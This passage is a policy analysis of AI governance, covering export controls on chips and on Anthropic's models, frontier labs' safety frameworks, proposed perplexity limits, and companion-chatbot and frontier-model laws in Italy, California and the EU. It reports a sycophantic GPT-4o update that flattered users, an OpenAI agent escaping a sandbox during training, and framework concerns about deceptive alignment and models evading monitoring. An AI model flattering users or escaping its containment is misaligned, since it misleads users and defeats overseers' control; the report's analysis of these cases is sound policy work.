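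The most recent reframing left almost all of the control system in place. The H200 is still on the control list, companies still apply to the same Bureau, and the Bureau still uses the score from 2023. Officials changed only how they decide applications. A later administration that feared Chinese training runs could go back to refusing licences without building anything new.

### Export controls on an AI model

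On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the same system to finished AI models, ordering Anthropic, which makes Claude, to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing of advanced models that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

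Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order covered even foreign employees of American companies and security specialists at partners abroad. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so it shut off both models for everyone.

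According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the government was concerned that someone had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safety restrictions. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that models already on the market carried the same risk.

An export control was a poor match for this problem. A bypass works for anyone who knows it, and the order left American criminals free to use the model. It also cut off foreign security teams that could have used the models for defence. Requiring Anthropic to fix the weakness, or to suspend Fable 5 until it did, would have been more direct. *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, published in the newsletter Out of Control, described the administration as "treating AI like a weapon", which explains why the order restricted access according to who was using the model.

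The available legal tools are at least as good an explanation. Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement without the usual rulemaking process. Lawfare, a website on national security law, notes that Commerce had already used this power to block chip sales to China but had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Such letters usually concern particular customers with possible links to weapons programmes, and Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. The diffusion rule would have given Commerce a control category for model weights, but the administration had withdrawn the rule a year earlier.

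Politics may also have played a part. According to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The two sides were still in court over a related Pentagon decision when the letter arrived.

On 26 June the department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 and allowed access for their foreign staff and Anthropic's, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day.

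The episode still changed what companies expect. R Street, which favours free markets, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress both regard the result as compulsory approval that is voluntary only in name. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) also calls it a licensing system in practice. By then, OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A technology industry source in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) warned that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if Washington could switch it off. By that reasoning, the order worked against the administration's aim of making other countries rely on American technology.

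### Whether the chip controls work

Some evidence that the chip controls have had an effect comes from DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that the ban on advanced chips was. By then the 2023 rule had ended legal sales of the H800 to China.

One founder's complaint is not enough to establish how far Chinese developers would have got without the controls. Nvidia was well ahead before 2022, and American companies have spent enormous sums on data centres. Separate American controls on chipmaking machines may have contributed more to a shortage of chips in China than the thresholds, which restrict what Nvidia can sell. Chinese developers may also be able to use restricted chips without importing them, by renting computing power. In 2023 the Bureau was already asking the public about the risks of companies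 that rent it out.

Critics argue that export controls create the competitors they are meant to hold back. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American chips. Diffie and Landau describe a similar effect with encryption, where European and Asian companies were willing to serve customers that American companies had to turn away.

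Encryption was much easier to replace than advanced chips are, however. A programmer anywhere could write encryption software and copy it for free, while advanced chips require factories and machines that few companies can build. The encryption rules failed within a decade of the internet's arrival, but chip controls could hold back a determined buyer for longer, even if their thresholds are badly chosen.

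A model like Mythos 5 is software, but Anthropic keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users connect to them over the internet. One letter to Anthropic was enough to cut off every user in one day. If the weights leaked, people could copy them as easily as they once copied encryption programs, and a letter to Anthropic would no longer be enough.

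## Case history: AI laboratories and the dangerous-capability framing

Three of the companies that build the most capable AI models published their own safety frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024, well before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. Each framework described the danger mainly as a model with an extreme ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and relied on testing for that ability before public release. A company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, so if the first framing lasts, the difficulty of changing the text cannot be the reason.

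### Three frameworks in eight months

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the first version defined capability levels and the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It promised to pause both development and release if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before a model reached that level.

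OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023 as a trial version, intended to protect against "catastrophic risks posed by increasingly powerful models" (OpenAI, 2023). Staff would grade each model from low to critical in four areas: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act without human direction. OpenAI would not release a model that still scored above medium with its safeguards in place. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with thresholds called critical capability levels.

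The companies also considered risks other than misuse. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both planned to test whether a model could act on its own, and Anthropic's promise to pause applied to training as well as release. But they wrote much less about models that might behave badly without anyone asking them to. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, found only one sentence on alignment (making a model pursue the aims its developers intend) in OpenAI's first version. The emphasis on misuse made sense at the time because the models were mostly chatbots that answered questions, so the most likely route to a disaster was a person asking one for help.

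### Tests, filters and guarded weights

Under a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff test a new model for dangerous abilities. If it falls well short of the policy's thresholds, the company may release it with ordinary precautions, known as ASL-2. If it has passed a threshold, the company may release it only with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and only after another test confirms that these are enough.

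Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Its tests had not shown that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but the company could no longer rule this out. It added filters that check conversations for material on such weapons. It also tightened security around the model's weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave the computers that hold them. The filters depend on that security, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters.

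OpenAI reached a similar point with cyberattack in August 2026, when it concluded in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical ability, the top grade, in a forthcoming model called Astra. The original framing was therefore not a mistake. Nearly three years later, and before the model's release, the tests were raising the kind of alarm OpenAI had designed them to raise.

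### What the revisions added and dropped

The companies have changed their frameworks many times. These were the main changes:

| Date | Framework | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims its developers did not intend |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Dropped persuasion, loosened the release rule and added misalignment during internal use |
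| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Added harmful manipulation and more oversight of internal use |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Replaced the promise to pause with risk reports, a safety roadmap and recommendations for the whole industry |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Added a new tier of capability levels, raised security standards, and merged misalignment with the risk of AI speeding up AI research |
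| May 2026 | OpenAI's separate governance framework | Covered harmful manipulation, loss of control and incident response |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion. OpenAI dropped it from its safety framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict using its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and on watching for violations after release. Five months later, Google DeepMind introduced thresholds for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. The two companies had much the same evidence about what chatbots could do, so the evidence alone cannot explain both decisions.

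Manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents in 2026, when the *Frontier Governance Framework* listed it next to loss of control. OpenAI wrote this framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and the EU's code of practice names harmful manipulation as a risk that developers must assess. OpenAI (2026) still calls the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. It has layered the new document on the old one, much as Melbourne kept its AI detector alongside secure assessment.

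Some revisions weakened the safeguards. OpenAI's first framework ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. Fortune reported that under the second, the company would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released a similar model.

Anthropic kept its promise to pause in the policy through version 2.2, in May 2025. When it replaced the promise in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists outside review of the company's risk reports and an appendix of commitments relating to competitors. By version 3.4, in July 2026, the AI Safety Levels that had organised the first policy appeared in the contents only as the subject of an appendix. So Anthropic changed the policy's basic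 design from fixed levels that trigger safeguards to regular reports on overall risk.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing its second framework, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It praised poor ideas and encouraged people who were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

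In its 2 May account, OpenAI said it had started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like being agreed with, and the new signal seems to have weakened an older one that had limited flattery. The update went through the usual tests before release, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its manner was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured flattery, and the company released the update.

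A test for dangerous capabilities could not have caught the flattery, because the update did not give the model a dangerous new ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself. It defines "severe harm" as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A single flattering conversation falls far short of that, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users a week, so small harms across many conversations could add up to a large one without crossing a threshold.

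The framing did not necessarily cause the failure. OpenAI never intended the Preparedness Framework to cover every harm, and its published guidelines for model behavior already discouraged flattery. The company gave more weight to good user ratings, which matter commercially, than to testers' doubts. The framing may have had a narrower effect, by determining which findings could stop a release. In April 2025, a written rule allowed a bad biology test result to do so, but no such rule covered testers' unease.

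OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. It made both changes in its ordinary release process, without adding a fourth category to the Preparedness Framework.

### Models at work before release

A company can use a new model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. Staff have it write code, run experiments and help design its successor. Misuse filters do little at this stage because the users are employees. The danger is more likely to come from the model itself, which may be running as an agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) with access to the company's computers. A safety check made only just before release comes too late to address this danger.

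During 2026 OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment. OpenAI said the pause came at "a real competitive cost". No rule about release would have prevented the escape, because it happened during training.

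By then the frameworks had begun to cover internal use. AI Lab Watch thought the second version of OpenAI's framework was much better than the first on this point, but found its safeguards against misalignment too vague to count as a commitment. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes levels at which a model might reason well enough to undermine human control. The company described these levels as exploratory and did not say how much of that risk it would accept. It still planned its main risk assessment for a model's first release outside the company.

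Outsiders find internal use hard to check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers figures on how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusually wide access for its study of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That is a reasonable concern, but readers have to trust METR on the most important part.

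### A delayed training run and a 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed moving the checks earlier still. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called for legal duties for all leading developers and announced steps Anthropic would take on its own. The company had long supported mandatory risk assessments for models on sale, and Amodei now wanted assessments whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally.

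Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company had decided that the next generation required better alignment and security than it had at the time.

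The other step is an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for the law. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one, before people lose track of what is happening.

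Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated what these steps would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median estimates, all of them very uncertain:

| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

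The same forecasters expected the six-week delay in pretraining to put off dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, though they thought this a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and Anthropic can use what it learns when training starts. The forecast is evidence against presenting the delay as a way of slowing AI down, but it does not measure progress on Anthropic's main stated purpose, which was to gain time to secure the weights and improve alignment.

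Lifland's group disagrees with Amodei about what to limit. It would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block individual models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. The cap addresses the danger of research moving too fast, whereas the 2023 frameworks addressed dangers in the finished model.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a different proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Laboratories would agree on the limits and could pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The suggested measure was perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin notes that the post does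 not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The text is split into *n* tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the model gives a probability *p* to each token that actually comes next. Researchers usually report the logarithm, which is the same thing as pretraining loss:

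log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Lower scores are better. In natural logarithms, a model that always gives the right token a probability of one half scores ln 2, or about 0.693. OpenAI's chief scientist expects further transformative abilities to appear near that level, at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70. An improvement of only 0.02 makes a model e²⁰ times, or about 485 million times, more likely to produce a given 1,000-token program exactly.

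OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case a week before Altman and Brockman. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most modern AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, and published OpenAI's own scores. He proposed that developers commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", until people could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

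OpenAI's scores cover 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would take eleven months at the earlier rate but about seven weeks at the later one. Seven weeks would leave little time to develop new monitoring methods between one limit and the next.

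Comparing companies by this measure is difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict the same program equally well, and the logarithms add up to 700 for both. If one company splits the program into 1,000 tokens, its model scores 0.70. If the other splits it into 1,250, its model scores 0.56 and seems far more advanced. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion. The companies would also need to test on the same text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

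Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the proposal but thought perplexity leaves out at least half of what matters. OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became much more capable. Nearly all of the improvement came after pretraining.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve in return for OpenAI's and called loss an excellent research tool. But loss does not cover reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. A Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the figures Kaplan used, which combine a loss curve with a general capability score.

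| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit set between the last two would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also thought companies could cheat by changing their training in ways that worsened the loss but not the model. And a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

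The examples are from 2024 and 2025, when reinforcement learning was producing most of the gains. Pretraining has since become important again, and Mowshowitz reports a large improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so loss may be a better guide now than when OpenAI trained o3. But if a limit stopped pretraining from advancing, companies would again rely mainly on reinforcement learning to improve their models, and Kaplan's objection would apply most strongly once the limit was working. A perplexity limit would define the danger by one stage of production, much as the chip rules did when they focused on training and let Nvidia sell the H20.

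Besides loss, Kaplan would track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention paid to that speedup and to whether people are getting better at monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic both want to keep AI from advancing faster than people can supervise it, so their disagreement is the kind that Schön and Rein thought facts could settle, at least in part. Companies could publish each new model's loss and its capability after all training, and see how often the two diverge.

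The first measure the laboratories choose may still be hard to replace. Altman hopes to discuss perplexity as part of the standards that laboratories promised the White House they would develop. At present, a company can drop the idea by publishing another blog post. Once several companies have built tests around a measure and auditors have learned to check it, a rival would have to be much better to displace it. For now, perplexity has an advantage because OpenAI has already published scores going back to GPT-3.5.

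### Whether frequent revision rules out lock-in

Anthropic published at least eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. Such frequent revision does not rule out lock-in, because theories of lock-in also predict that text will change quickly, since it is easy to replace. The number of versions matters less than whether the revisions changed the description of the danger.

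Some did, especially on internal use and in Anthropic's move from fixed levels to risk reports. Others left the first design intact. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers and lists capability thresholds as the first common element. Companies such as Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada wrote their policies after the first three and had no old framework to protect, yet they chose a similar design. In Arthur's terms, they may have gained by using a format that regulators and outside testers already understood. More directly, companies had promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. As with Australian universities and their regulator, the policies are similar partly because they follow from one shared decision.

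For biological weapons and cyberattack, nobody has an obvious replacement for testing what a model can do, so keeping those tests is not lock-in. Internal use is a stronger candidate for lock-in, because a company could have run its risk assessment earlier. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each took about 16 months from their first framework to the version that gave internal use more attention. Rewriting a document does not take that long, and there was little to switch away from. Competition is a better explanation for the delay, since an assessment before internal use delays the research that keeps a company ahead. It would also account for OpenAI's exception for models that rivals have already matched, and for Anthropic's commitments relating to competitors.

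The expensive parts of the architecture are the filters, the security around the weights, the test suites and the specialists who run them, and companies put most of these in place to guard against misuse. Recent state laws that require large developers to publish frameworks give companies another reason to keep the existing format. If the first framing persists, it will probably be in how companies spend money and computing power, because they can rewrite a policy without changing that spending. Anthropic has started to publish figures on how it divides its computing power. If detailed enough, these figures could show whether research on how models behave inside the company gets more resources as the written policy gives it more weight.

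## Comparisons: the same risk under different first framings

As with the Danish universities, comparing regulators comes closer to showing whether framing shapes safeguards than following one institution at a time. If two regulators face the same product but start from different framings, the product cannot explain why their safeguards differ, though their legal powers, their politics and the year they acted still might. Companion chatbots and general-purpose AI models are useful cases because officials in Europe and the United States started from clearly different descriptions of each.

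### Replika and ChatGPT in Italy

A companion chatbot plays a friend, therapist or romantic partner and continues the relationship across conversations. Replika, made by the San Francisco company Luka, has been available since 2017. On 2 February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, and Luka blocked the service in Italy.

The Garante had noticed the psychological danger. Inquirer Technology's *Italy bans US-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* quotes its warning that a chatbot that intervenes in people's moods "may increase the risks for individuals still in a developmental stage". But the Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on how organisations use personal data, and most of its six conditions for Replika's return came from that law. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del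 10 aprile 2025* (2025) lists them. Luka had to show users an updated privacy policy, put an age check on every registration page, stop a rejected child from entering another birth date, and let people see, correct and delete their data. It also had to submit plans for keeping out under-18s and for letting users flag inappropriate replies. Luka met the birth-date condition with a 24-hour block that relied on account details and a browser cookie. None of the conditions covered what Replika should do if an adult talked about suicide.

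In May 2025 the authority announced a €5 million fine against Luka in a press release, Garante privacy's *AI*. It had found that in February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis under the GDPR, such as consent, for using the data. The age checks still had flaws. An appeal was pending at the time.

ChatGPT went through a similar process. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach, the Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italians' data. Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* sets out the terms for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used data, stop citing its contract with users as its reason for training on their conversations, and let people correct or erase false statements about themselves. It also had to check users' ages and run a publicity campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. In November 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million.

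The Court of Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the rules. A company established in one EU country answers mainly to that country's authority on cross-border matters, and the Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary nine months before the fine. According to Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Garante should therefore have sent the case to Ireland. The Garante had argued that this rule did not cover infringements already complete. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the charges remain open and that the court split the costs because the question was new.

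The temporary ban had more effect than the fine. Within weeks of the ban, OpenAI published a privacy notice, gave users a way to opt out of training, and introduced an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

### Deaths, lawsuits and California's SB 243

The deaths of users drew American officials' attention to companion chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, a site where people create AI characters and talk to them. A lawsuit that October made the case widely known. Character.AI settled several such lawsuits in 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

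In August 2025, 44 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to the main chatbot companies, asking them to see children "through the eyes of a parent, not the eyes of a predator" (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* (Cole, 2025) lists Luka among the recipients. Luka received this warning about child safety three months after the Garante had announced a fine over legal bases and notices. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they monitored their chatbots' effects on children and what they did with personal information from the conversations.

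California passed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in October 2025. *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early draft, describes Setzer's death and another teenager's self-harm, and quotes the bill's author calling the chatbots "uniquely addictive". The table compares the final text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), with the conditions Italy set for Replika.

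| Safeguard | Italy's conditions for Replika, 2023 | California's SB 243, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy policy and data rights | Required | Not covered |
| Age check | Required at registration | Not required; extra duties apply to users the company knows are minors |
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI | Not covered | Required if a reasonable person might be misled, and always for known minors |
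| Response to suicidal thoughts | Not covered | Published protocol, with referral to a crisis service |
| Breaks | Not covered | Reminder every three hours for known minors |
| Sexual content | Way to flag inappropriate replies | Reasonable steps to keep it from known minors |
| Reporting | Plans to the data-protection authority | Yearly figures to the Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027 |
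| Enforcement | Blocking orders and fines | Lawsuits by injured people, for at least $1,000 per violation |

The lists barely overlap, and each lacks something useful that the other has. SB 243's strongest protections apply only to known minors, but the law doesn't require companies to find out who is a minor, so a company that never checks has fewer obligations. California has partly addressed this with a separate law, AB 1043, which from 2027 will require operating systems to tell apps a user's age bracket. The Italian conditions focused on age checks but included nothing for adults in a crisis.

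SB 243 also became weaker while the description of the danger stayed the same. The March 2025 draft would have stopped chatbots from encouraging people to use them more and from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, the pattern that makes slot machines hard to leave. It would also have required regular outside audits and reminders every three hours for all users. Legislators dropped the audits and the limits on rewards, and kept the reminders only for users known to be minors. Industry groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, had opposed the bill, and the committee had warned of conflicts with the constitutional right to free speech. Courts had blocked two earlier Californian laws, one on addictive feeds and one on online services for children.

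Limits on use came back a year later, in September 2026, when the governor signed a set of bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). The same package penalises technology companies for harm to children, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). The idea of limiting use had been available all along, so the first description did not keep legislators from thinking of it.

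### Privacy returns in the Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI ended open-ended conversations for under-18s in 2025 (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). That safeguard suits a company that sees the danger as harmful conversations, but it does nothing about past conversations, which the company still held when it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, the date given in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

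Character.AI proposed to sell its business together with its users' chats. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, about a tenth of which belonged to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm and eating disorders with "therapist" characters. The company's privacy policy had said that it did not sell personal information for money. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a promise that one "therapist" character made to a tester: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

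The data for sale also included risk scores for users the company had flagged. The scores probably came from its efforts to protect people. To refer someone to a crisis line, a company has to check what they write for signs of suicidal thoughts, and a record of who showed such signs is among the most sensitive data it can hold. SB 243 keeps personal information out of the yearly reports to the state but doesn't limit the records companies keep.

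The company's standard sale contract included none of the nine conditions on data use that 39 states and the District of Columbia had requested, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, partly because the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. Jones wanted the court to wait until it knew whether the company had ever had the right to collect the data. The Garante had raised much the same issue with Luka in 2023.

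On 2 December the company announced a winning bid of over $32 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which is backed by an investment firm. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), users' information will move with the platform so that they can keep their accounts, but data from under-18s will not. The bankruptcy court has not yet approved the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

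If the court approves these terms, the states will have won protection for children but not for adults, whose conversations are just as private. Although the states objected on privacy grounds, their case drew much of its force from child safety. But the weak protection for adults predates any framing of chatbots. The United States has no general federal privacy law that would bind a buyer as the GDPR does in Europe.

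### From products to models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act treated AI much as EU law treats machinery or toys. The rules depended on a system's intended purpose, which the provider stated. If that purpose was on a list of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or judging credit, the provider had to manage the risks, keep records, arrange human oversight and show that the system met the requirements before selling it. For most chatbots, the main duty was to tell people that they were talking to a machine.

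A model that can write a poem, screen job applicants or help with a chemistry problem does not fit this scheme, because it has no single intended purpose. Under the 2021 proposal, its developer could sell it without naming a high-risk use, and a customer who then used it to screen applicants would take on the provider's duties. The developer would have almost no duties, even though the customer would know little about how the model worked.

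The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, began working on this gap in late 2021. It adopted a text with a section on general-purpose AI on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. The correction therefore began before ChatGPT, which usually gets the credit for it, though ChatGPT's release did expand it. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for the makers of the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy resisted these duties that November, preferring codes of conduct. The final compromise in December gave general-purpose models their own chapter, whose duties took effect in August 2025.

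The result is an example of layering. The product rules remain, and every developer of a general-purpose model must also give technical information to the companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties on testing, security and incidents.

### Catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois

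Some American states first framed the risk around the most capable models. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with weapons of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks like those the laboratories had already begun to write for themselves.

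| | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a decision by the Commission | More than 10²⁶ training operations; the main duties also require revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks and secure the model | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model |
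| Incidents | Report serious ones without undue delay | Report critical ones within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Use inside the company | Mostly outside the Act until the model reaches the market | Regular summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Other duties | Copyright policy, training-data summary, documents for companies using the model | Protection for whistleblowers |

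New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also covers developers with revenue above $500 million but allows them only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

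The first framings left their clearest mark on the rules for internal use. Product law usually applies once a product reaches the market, so it usually doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. A law about catastrophes need not depend on a sale, and SB 53 covers models both on the market and in internal use. But framing may not explain the whole difference. The European Union adopted the AI Act mainly under its power to regulate the single market, which pushes any law towards products and sales. California also wrote its law four years after the Commission's proposal, when companies had begun to use their models for research on new ones.

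### Counting the computation used in training

Europe and California both decide which models need the most attention with a training-compute threshold, a rule that applies once the number of calculations used to train a model passes a set figure. For a standard language model the number is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. According to its technical report, DeepSeek's V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

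Running at 30 per cent of their top speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 39 days and the California threshold of 10²⁶ in a little over a year. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's heaviest duties but would not count as a frontier model in California.

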